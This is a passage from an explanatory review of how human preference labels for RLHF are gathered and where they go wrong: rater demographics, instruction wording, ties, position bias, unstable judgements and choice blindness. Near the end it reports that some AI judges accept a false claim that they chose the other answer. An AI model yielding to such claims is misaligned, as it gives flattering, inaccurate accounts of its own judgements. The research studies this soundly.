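Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models separately on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or White participants' ratings scored nearly 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings, even though the conservative and Black participants had given the higher scores. One possible reason is that generous ratings put less pressure on a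 model to improve.

The scoring may also have contributed to this result. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the trained models, and any such judge applies a particular standard of emotional awareness. If that standard is closer to the liberal participants' view, the model trained on their ratings will score higher without being better by everyone's standards. The grades agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but this offers little reassurance unless the experts represent all the groups.

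Decisions about the data affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, while training on the majority vote lowered it by 0.158. That 0.084 difference is more than twice the effect of switching between male and female raters. Five-point ratings also did better than yes-or-no ones (0.242 against 0.198), and direct preference optimisation did far better than a reinforcement learning method on the same data.

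The result for majority voting partly reflects how much data each method keeps. Each answer had about three ratings, and keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed left roughly 15% of the answers and reduced toxicity by only 0.039. The amount of data doesn't explain everything, because averaging each answer's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, while using one rater's rating per answer reduced it by 0.146 with the same number of training items. The ratings that a majority vote discards evidently held useful information, at least for reducing toxicity.

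### What people ask for

Comparisons record what people choose but not why. PRISM's participants also described in their own words how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed all 1,500 replies. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendliness and care at 23%, then usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

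People who asked for the truth didn't always mean the same thing. Some wanted claims backed by reliable sources or expert consensus. Others wanted all sides of a question so they could make up their own minds, and some wanted knowledge even when it is unpopular. Two raters who are both trying to reward truthfulness may therefore pick opposite answers about a disputed subject.

Some requests conflict. About 15% of participants mentioned whether a model should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. A reward model that learns the average will score warm, human-like answers higher, even though the smaller group finds them "very creepy". Many participants also attached conditions to their requests, such as avoiding rude language unless the user asks for it, which a simple choice between two answers doesn't record.

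Groups differed in some of the qualities they asked for. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for friendliness and care. People from Latin America were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, which includes admitting uncertainty. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tested many combinations without prior hypotheses, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

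The replies also averaged only 40 words and came from English-speaking crowdworkers, few of them from Africa, South America or Asia. Someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. The percentages therefore show which qualities people thought to mention, and probably understate how many would want each one if asked directly.

### What specialists add

Raters who want accurate answers may still fail to recognise errors. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of PRISM's conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. But an expert on Italian comics kept questioning the model until it invented something, and noticed the invention. The sample is tiny, but the errors were of a kind that only a knowledgeable reader would notice, such as a made-up book title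 credited to a real author.

Extra time doesn't always make up for missing knowledge. In 2023, Rein and colleagues tested this with GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields, with free use of the web, spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People with or studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%. Participants were answering questions rather than rating model answers, but a rater who can't find the right answer in half an hour will struggle to tell a correct explanation from a polished wrong one.

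The experts' 65% score also shows the limits of expertise, since it rises only to 74% after leaving out mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Experts have more room to disagree on open-ended work, because two doctors may accept the same facts and still differ on how much to warn a patient. Even the researchers who designed OpenAI's summarisation task often disagreed with each other.

Developers have been moving towards paid professionals, such as the software engineers hired to improve Anthropic's coding tool. This should reduce errors caused by raters' lack of knowledge, but it also changes which values the raters hold. In PRISM, people with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 12 points more likely to ask for prudence, but 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. A developer that hires only people with these degrees to judge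 medical answers may get more accurate answers in a drier style than most patients want. Developers could avoid letting doctors decide both accuracy and tone by using a separate pool for each, along the lines Coyne suggests.

### Did raters teach models to "delve"?

ChatGPT became known for using words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more often than most people do. According to a popular explanation, which a Guardian newsletter helped spread in 2024, "delve" is common in Nigerian business English and outsourced African workers passed it on to the model through their feedback.

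A mild preference among a small minority of raters could be enough to make a word much more common in a model's answers. Suppose a tenth of the raters prefer an answer with "delve" to an otherwise identical one 70% of the time, and the rest have no preference. Answers with the word then win 52% of comparisons and get a reward 0.08 higher. With the weak penalty that OpenAI used for its summarisers, ideal training would multiply the odds of using the word by about five, so a word that appeared in 1% of answers would appear in nearly 5%.

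Evidence about who the raters were is much weaker. Ouyang and colleagues published nationality figures that fit 18 people: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one each from seven other countries, of which only Zimbabwe is in Africa. Fewer than half of the contractors answered the survey, and it predates ChatGPT, whose raters may have come from elsewhere. OpenAI used workers in Kenya through an outsourcing company, but the work reported in the news was labelling toxic text for a filter rather than ranking answers.

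In the most direct study of the question, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward identified 21 words that had become much more common in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were writing with language models. They found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data were the cause. Comparisons between models were consistent with human feedback playing a part. But in an exploratory online experiment, participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words, which is a problem for a theory based on that word.

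Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), gives stronger evidence about feedback in general. They identified words that one of Meta's Llama models seemed to have picked up from feedback training. They then imitated the labelling process by asking people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. Participants systematically preferred the versions with them.

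This makes it likely that human feedback contributes to overused vocabulary, but it doesn't show that regional English is the reason. Raters anywhere might take "intricate" as a sign of careful writing, which would make the word a surface cue like length or a confident tone. InstructGPT's contractors also wrote example answers for the model to imitate, so it could have picked up their vocabulary without anyone preferring it. Later models can also learn an overused word from text that an earlier model wrote.

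The claim that raters spread these words has reasonable support, but tracing them to African English is still a guess. To support that regional explanation, researchers would have to show the same pairs of texts to raters from Nigeria and, say, Ohio, and find that the Nigerians favour "delve" more. The developer would then have to disclose how many of its labels came from each place.

### Raters who ask an AI

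Some raters may be submitting a language model's opinion instead of their own. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk summarise scientific abstracts, and estimated from keystroke records and a text classifier that 33–46% of them had used a language model. The study was small, and summarising is an obvious task to hand to a model, so the rate among people who rank answers could be quite different.

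There seems to be no published estimate of how often raters use AI for preference ranking. Zhang and colleagues removed raters they suspected of using AI to write explanations, but didn't count them separately from people removed for other reasons. AI use is also harder to detect when the label is a single click. An auditor can notice when a written explanation sounds like a chatbot. But a rater who pastes in an explanation may still have chosen the answer personally, and one who copies a chatbot's choice may write nothing.

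The effective number of raters falls when many of them consult the same model. If 40 out of 100 equally busy raters copy one model's choices, they count as a single rater with 40% of the labels, and the effective number drops from 100 to about six. Recruiting from more countries helps only if the new raters make their own choices. The copied labels also reflect a narrower set of tastes, since the models that Zhang and colleagues tested matched fewer than half of human preferences on the two value dimensions.

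Copying from the chatbot may even make the data look better. The 40 raters will agree with one another perfectly, respond quickly and repeat their choices as reliably as the chatbot does. They would tend to pass checks for agreement or consistency, which a careful rater with an unusual opinion might fail.

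## Instructions, question wording and the labelling screen

Developers explain the task to raters through written instructions, worked examples, the question above each pair of answers and the buttons below it. Changing any of these can change a label even if the rater and the answers stay the same.

### Three definitions of a good answer

Suppose a user with a knee injury asks for a week's exercise plan. Answer A is accurate but general, and recommends seeing a physiotherapist. Answer B is a detailed daily plan that includes one exercise most patients should avoid at that stage. A rater who notices these differences still can't choose without knowing how much completeness matters compared with safety.

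OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT had reason to pick B during training, when they put helpfulness first, and A in the final evaluation, when they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Under the evaluation instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues reproduce, raters could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. The knee question is medical, so this exception doesn't apply. In other cases, raters had to decide for themselves what counted as "much" and "slightly". For borderline cases, OpenAI told them to imagine which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

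Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training partly because they hadn't worked out when a model should refuse a request. A model that puts truth or safety first must sometimes refuse, but the acceptable risk differs between applications, and the model might learn to refuse innocent requests too. They also stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate about how people would use it. Instead, they asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

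For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta had raters judge helpfulness in one set of comparisons and safety in another, with separate guidelines, and trained a reward model on each set. Helpfulness raters and safety raters could therefore prefer different responses, which left Meta to decide how to combine the two rewards. The split affected what the reward models learned. The helpfulness model correctly predicted 63.2% of raters' choices in the helpfulness comparisons, while the safety model predicted only 56.2% of them.

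Meta also excluded from its safety data any pair in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer answers. Accuracy had no separate reward model, so helpfulness raters had to weigh it against completeness and everything else that makes an answer useful.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a set of tools for studying training on feedback, gave raters much more freedom. Its instructions suggested considering helpfulness, natural language, accuracy and taste, but told raters to decide in the end "based on your own preference". A rater who badly wants a plan could reasonably choose B.

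Other parts of the project limited that freedom. The researchers hired the 16 candidates who agreed most with five student members of the team on a set of test questions, and later dropped a rater whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. They also paid 25 cents per pair, estimating that a comparison would usually take a minute or less, which gave raters little reason to check facts.

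Clear instructions are hard to write. In another OpenAI task, raters scored how plausibly a text continued from its opening, from 1 (not at all plausible) to 7. A later passage in the same instructions gives two plausible continuations a score of 2, apparently a leftover from an earlier scale. All 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but people can all find a rule clear and still interpret it differently from one another.

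### Examples that people copy

Instructions usually include a few worked examples, and people may imitate features of them that the developer never meant to teach. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of test questions that crowdworkers had written for language models. They looked for the most common word pattern in each set of example questions, then counted how often it appeared in the crowdworkers' own questions.

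On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the questions people wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the questions people wrote, although there are many other ways to ask about duration. For two of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without seeing examples. The pattern was much less common when people hadn't seen examples, which is good evidence that the examples were a cause.

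Models also looked better than they were when tested only on questions with the copied patterns. When Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions with the common pattern, the smaller models scored an average of 55.9 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it. The gap was smaller for larger models, which scored 54.5 and 50.0.

These crowdworkers were writing questions, so the study doesn't show that raters copy preferences in the same way, though they plausibly do. In one AlpacaFarm example, the task is to give a synonym for the verb in "I love surfing". The first answer, "I hate surfing", is wrong, and the second adds a sentence about going surfing tomorrow instead of giving a synonym. The researchers tell raters to choose the first because it shows more effort to follow the instruction. A rater could take this as a narrow point about irrelevant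 answers or as a general rule to reward effort over correctness.

If every rater sees the same examples, any unintended lesson becomes a shared error. Parmar and colleagues suggest collecting a large, varied pool of examples and showing each rater a different random selection. For preference labels, many of these errors should then average out, provided the examples don't all share the same flaw.

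### Scores and comparisons can disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether a question's format changes people's preferences. They had people score single answers from 1 to 7, and separately had them compare the same answers in pairs, with the option to call a pair equal. They then checked whether the answer with the higher score in each pair had also won the direct comparison.

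Across 500 pairs, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In the remaining 14.2%, the formats produced opposite winners. Most of the paper's headline figure of roughly 60% disagreement therefore comes from pairs where only one format produced a tie. A seven-point scale produces many ties because it can't separate two answers that both deserve a 7, and people in this study often gave top marks. Still, when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

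Some of this inconsistency is ordinary disagreement between people. Even within the comparison format, one person's choice matched the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. The inconsistent pairs also tended to be the ones people saw as close in quality.

The format may also change what people pay attention to. Someone scoring a single answer checks it against the request, while someone comparing two answers looks for differences between them. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, people who compared two answers liked the second for its density and found the first dull, while people who scored them separately marked the second down for being too dense and not following the task. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which people give denser answers higher scores but care more about accuracy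 when comparing, so the direction of the effect isn't settled.

The format in which people judged answers also affected which reward model did better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because human labels were too expensive. They used each model to pick the best of 64 answers, and people then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparison, selecting with the score-trained model raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points, and selecting with the comparison-trained model raised it by 11.2. When people judged by scores, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, respectively.

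A team that evaluated by comparison would conclude that training on comparisons worked twice as well, while a team that evaluated by scores would see little difference. The amount of data probably doesn't explain this, because the two reward models learned from about the same number of labels after Bansal and colleagues discarded the ties.

### Changing the question

Developers can also reword the question so that raters judge in the way the training method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with sequences of decisions, where a good decision doesn't always lead to a good result. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50.

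Most training methods for such tasks assume that people add up the points within each clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = sigmoid(points in clip 1 − points in clip 2)

An alternative is that people judge by regret, meaning the value a clip gives up compared with the best possible decisions:

P(clip 1 preferred) = sigmoid(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. In clip 1 it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. In clip 2 it makes three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3. If people add up the points, 88% prefer clip 1. But clip 2 has no regret, because the vehicle can still score the maximum of 40 points. Clip 1 leaves it 13 moves away, so the best possible total falls to 36, a regret of 4. If people judge by regret, 98% prefer clip 2. A training method that assumes the wrong rule would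 treat those choices as evidence that people dislike coins or value wandering.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught everyone the value of each object, so that differences in the labels would reflect how people judged and not what they wanted. They then compared ordinary labelling with several interventions:

| Intervention | People per group | Significant shift towards adding up points | Significant shift towards regret |
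|---|---|---|---|
| Show the total or the regret for each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then collect labels in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes | No |

Showing people the numbers worked even when they weren't told to use them, but a real developer couldn't do this because the true reward is unknown. Training is more practical, though harder to transfer to a new task. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating in the second game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. People also tended to judge by regret without any training, which left less room for a shift toward it.

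To encourage labellers to add up points, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and saw a shift they describe as relatively small. The question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved labels slightly towards regret, but not significantly.

In a later version, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, another question asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" It was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it earned. The question did not shift labels significantly towards that rule, but did shift them significantly towards regret. A developer would need to test a new question on real people before relying on it.

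Labels that fit the assumed rule better usually led to better rewards, meaning that a vehicle trained on those rewards more often behaved almost perfectly. The exception was labels from people who had learned to add up points. These fit that rule much better than labels from untrained people, but the rewards learned from them did worse.

Some of the groups were very small. The statistical tests also appear to treat each label as independent evidence, although each person supplied about 50, so a few people with the same habits could have made a result look more certain than it was. The study also involved vehicles on a grid, whereas the rules largely coincide when a chatbot gives a single answer, because there is no later decision to consider.

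The distinction could matter more for AI agents that work through many steps. An agent might delete a folder without checking for a backup and still finish the job because nobody needed the files. Raters asked "Which attempt had the better outcome?" would favour this agent if it finished sooner, but raters asked "Which attempt showed better judgement?" probably wouldn't.

### What raters believe about the agent

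Whether a risky choice is a good one depends on the skill of whoever carries it out. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) compare a short road along a cliff with a longer road inland. Only a skilled driver should take the short road. If raters see a car drive safely along the cliff and assume it will always drive that well, their approval could teach a worse driver to take the same road.

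Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect labels. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, a second watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other showed more cautious driving, and all of the driving was legal.

People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.31. If we pair each person in one group with each person in the other, the share of pairs in which the person who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the share in which the person who saw good driving is. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

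The result also comes from a selected part of the data. Only 146 of 259 participants passed the quality checks. The researchers randomly removed eight of those to leave 46 per group, then analysed only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. This may have reduced noise, but the effect on ordinary, less certain labels is unknown.

A simulation shows why raters' beliefs about an agent's reliability might matter. Accurate beliefs usually helped the agent, but not always. An agent that moved at random half the time earned an average of −7.4 points when simulated raters knew how unreliable it was, and −8.5 when they assumed it never moved at random. But an agent that moved at random only a tenth of the time earned more with raters who wrongly assumed it never did (3.1 points) than with raters who knew its error rate (1.5).

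Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limits and regularly showing them how the latest version behaves. Telling raters what their labels are for may also change how they label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed a system would learn from their answers sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it better norms.

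### Ties and forced choices

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers. Fifteen prefer A, five prefer B, and 80 see no difference. The reward depends heavily on what the screen lets those 80 do:

| What the 80 undecided raters do | Share of recorded choices for A | A's reward lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a tie, which the developer discards | 75% | +1.10 |
| Choose at random | 55% | +0.20 |
| Choose the more polished answer, which is B for 70% of them | 39% | −0.45 |

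For InstructGPT, OpenAI encouraged raters to mark ties between answers of similar quality, then dropped the ties when it trained the reward model. This keeps out guesses and choices based on surface cues from undecided raters, but it can make a mild overall preference look strong.

The AlpacaFarm researchers did not let raters call a tie. Raters had to pick the better answer and say whether it was better or only slightly better, and they were told to use the "slightly" options as rarely as possible. Those options made up about 18% of the labels, and the researchers treated them the same as the rest in training.

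For Llama 2, Meta also made raters choose one of two answers, but it recorded how strongly they preferred it. The scale ran from "significantly better" down to an option that covered both negligible differences and uncertainty. In training, Meta aimed for a larger gap between the two answers' rewards when the rater's preference was stronger. The helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the strongest preferences but only 54.7% of the weakest. However, a rater who has checked both answers and finds them equal gives the same lowest label as one who couldn't understand either.

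If raters can only mark a plain tie, two excellent answers and two terrible ones receive the same label. For a small comparison in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), two of the researchers used separate options for "both good" and "both poor". This distinction helps when evaluating a model, but a standard reward model can't use it because it learns only from differences between answers.

### Left and right

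Raters may also favour an answer because of where it appears on the screen. Suppose 60% would prefer answer A if position had no effect, but being on the left adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds of being chosen. A then wins 71% of comparisons when it is on the left and 48% when it is on the right. If the software always puts a new model's answers on the right, the model's developers could reject a real improvement. If the software randomises the order, A wins 59% overall, close to the original 60%.

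Randomising the order of the answers takes little effort, and *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* did it as a precaution, along with hiding which model had written each answer. There is little direct evidence of how strongly position affects people who compare chatbot answers. In Bansal and colleagues' 500 human comparisons, the second answer won 37.1% of the time and the first won 32.0%, with the rest tied. If position had no effect, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in six, and the second answers may have been slightly better. When Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the rater, they showed it every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed.

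### One score or several

A rater who gives a single overall preference has to trade one quality against another, and the label doesn't record how they did so. *Helpful or Safe?* used reward models to rescore 500 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with preference labels from an AI model. Two general-purpose models agreed with the original choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a model trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly less than chance. The labels seem to favour helpfulness when it conflicts with safety, and anyone who trains on them adopts that trade-off.

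Asking raters for several scores makes the trade-off visible. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities before saying which answer they preferred and how strongly. They also justified each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words and briefly explained their final choice.

Asking raters for several scores takes more time, and the scores may be less independent than they look, because a rater's overall impression can influence all of them. Hosking and colleagues suspected this of their own raters. The developer also has to decide what to do with the extra scores. InstructGPT's raters marked each answer for overall quality and a list of possible faults, but the reward model was trained only on their rankings.

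### Permission to skip or look things up

HelpSteer3's raters were allowed to check facts with a search engine, using sources without a paywall, but not to copy text from a chatbot. Searching lets a careful rater catch a wrong date, but not an error that only a subscription journal would reveal. It also helps only if the rater has time, and the InstructGPT screen showed raters a running total of the time they had spent.

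The same raters had instructions to flag and skip any task in which an answer contained more than trivial code. OpenAI's screen also let raters skip requests whose meaning was very unclear. Skipping is usually better than guessing, but it changes which subjects the reward model learns about. If raters skip most questions about tax law, the reward model has to judge tax answers by what it learned from other subjects, perhaps ones where good answers tended to sound confident. A developer can fix this by sending skipped items to specialists, as long as the software records why the rater skipped them.

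### A survey and a set of rules

Survey researchers have studied many of these choices for decades. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a model may produce.

Raters need different instructions depending on whether they are acting as survey respondents or as moderators, because a survey should find out what people think without leading questions, while a moderator should apply a policy without letting personal opinions interfere. Meta removed pairs in which raters preferred the unsafe answer, which would be hard to defend in an opinion poll but makes sense as enforcement of a rule. AlpacaFarm asked raters for their personal preferences, which is closer to a survey, but its researchers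 chose raters who agreed with them, as someone recruiting moderators would.

D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current RLHF projects fall short of established survey standards in four areas. One is construct validity, meaning whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, raters asked to choose the more "helpful" answer may be judging how helpful it looks. The others are defining whose views the raters represent, combining their answers, and interpreting the result. RLHF can also be seen as a form of content moderation, but its rules are hard to examine because developers build them into the model through training. A website's users can at least read its published rules and see when it removes a post.

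This argument is strongest when a developer claims that its model reflects human values in general. It is weaker when raters openly stand in for the developer, one of the roles Coyne describes. Even then, outsiders would need to see the developer's policy to judge it.

D'Alonzo and colleagues also read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards. They conclude that current disclosure is too limited for outsiders to properly assess how these systems treat people with different values. Their close reading covers one developer, but Coyne finds a similar problem more widely, with the reasons for labelling choices in technical reports often "partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated".

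*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed that developers disclose how they check the quality of feedback and the consistency between raters. The resulting figures are hard to interpret without the instructions given to raters, because a high agreement rate could mean that raters share a preference or that they have all learned to apply the same rule.

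## Whether a label records a stable judgement

A label may also not reflect any preference. The software prompts raters to choose, and a rater with no view will usually click on something. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out how often this happens before refining how they combine raters' choices. They draw on survey research and psychology, where researchers have long studied the problem.

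### Answers without opinions

The political scientist George Bishop asked people whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had invented, and a third gave a firm opinion (University of Cincinnati, 2019). Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In one version of the experiment, according to HuffPost, adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share of people with an opinion from 24% to 4%. Non-attitudes aren't always random. In a British study, *Fictitious issues revisited*, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on made-up policies, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first.

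People also form preferences on the spot, which psychologists call constructed preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. They described imaginary differences instead. A constructed preference can still be informative. If a rater prefers a cautious answer to a blunt one on three days out of four, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference. The label is much less useful if the choice depends on which answer was on the right.

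Third, raters may understand the same word differently. Suppose a user has just lost their job, and one answer explains redundancy pay while the other offers sympathy. Raters who take "helpful" to mean informative will pick the first answer, and those who take it to mean supportive will pick the second, even if they all agree on which is more informative. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance. Asking the same person twice won't reveal it, because each rater interprets the word the same way each time.

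### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in two public datasets with scores out of 100. One was PRISM, whose participants scored answers in their own conversations. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched. The cut-off for a similar pair was 0.9 out of 1 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had scored the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

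Both counts include differences that a careful rater should produce. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had both identical prompts and identical answers. Of the 240 PluriHarms pairs, about 106 differed in the direction the researchers expected, such as a higher harm score for a more graphic request about animal cruelty. The paper's appendix also gives a very different rate for PRISM, 55% of nearly 44,000 pairs at the same cut-off. PRISM shows people several answers to one prompt, so this larger pool probably contains many pairs whose answers deserved different scores.

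The exact repeats are better evidence. In 44 cases, the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt twice, with a gap of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by judging, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
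| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, counted as non-attitudes, but this result follows largely from how the researchers sorted the cases. They also chose the 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases can't show how often people contradict themselves. Someone who scored the greeting relative to the other answers on the screen could have had a reason for giving it both 10 and 100.

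PluriHarms offers a cleaner test of wording, because three of its similar pairs made the same request in different words. People scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In two of these pairs, the individual changes cancelled out in the average. One was a question about finding weaknesses in software, where 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, yet the averages were 48 and 49. The third pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored the two versions 100 and 0, and the average fell from 80 to 65. Adding more raters wouldn't remove that shift, though some people may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" in one version and maximising power output in the other.

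### Inconsistency and leniency

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters bias safety labels towards leniency. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If so, labels from inconsistent raters could make a model too permissive.

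This part of the analysis doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts. It groups prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates for each person

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / expected variance of as many of that person's scores picked at random

A low ratio means that a rater gives similar scores within a theme. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so a rater who carefully distinguishes mild privacy requests from severe ones will look inconsistent.

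A ceiling effect could also link consistency with strictness. Suppose two raters rank all prompts identically and never contradict themselves, but the strict rater scores everything 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. The lenient rater's scores run from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and the five prompts in one harmful theme get 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The strict rater gives those prompts 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The ratio of variance within the theme to overall variance is 0.23 for the lenient rater and 0.03 for the strict one. Dividing by each rater's overall variance doesn't remove the effect, because the ceiling reduces variance within the theme proportionally more than overall variance.

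The bottom of the scale has a similar effect. Of the three reworded pairs, ratings were steadiest for a harmless one about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which averaged 6 out of 100. Everyone scored the same 150 prompts, so the lenient raters can't have received milder ones, but a ceiling effect is still possible. A better test would repeat prompts from the middle of the scale a few days later and check whether the raters who contradict themselves are also the lenient ones.

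The paper's headline result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix simulates this with panels of five raters, counting a score above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the consistent half flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half flipped it for 11. The headline figure probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore seems to flip only the first 17 labels, or 11.3%. Some of those flips may be due to chance, since the label for a prompt that averages close to 50 could flip if any half of the raters were removed.

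Age, politics, education and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use raters' backgrounds to screen for it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

### When people don't notice a swapped choice

Wu tested the stability of raters' choices by switching some of them. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected. People pointed this out in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a rate of 87%.

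One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. On the next page, the same participant praised the "specific and accurate information" in an answer that called Lucifer a planet.

Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped answer, while 34.5% still matched the answer the person had originally chosen and 35.5% were too vague to tell. AI models did most of this sorting, so the shares are approximate. The people whose explanations matched their original choice apparently remembered why they had made it and didn't read the new page closely.

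A rater can pick the more accurate answer for a good reason and then fail to notice that a later page shows a different text, so a missed swap doesn't show that the first choice was wrong. The software had also recorded the original choice before the swap, and ordinary labelling software doesn't swap answers. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference labels. It matters more for written justifications, which some developers collect to check quality, because raters can write a fluent reason for an answer they rejected.

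Asking people to choose again tests stability more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters preferred the same answer on 68% of repeats after three days. Those who had called an answer "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". It is plausible that stronger preferences are more stable, but a gap this size in so few cases could be chance.

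### Telling AI judges that they chose the other answer

In a second experiment, Wu gave fifteen AI judges a similar test. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other answer. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. The judges had an advantage over the people because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation.

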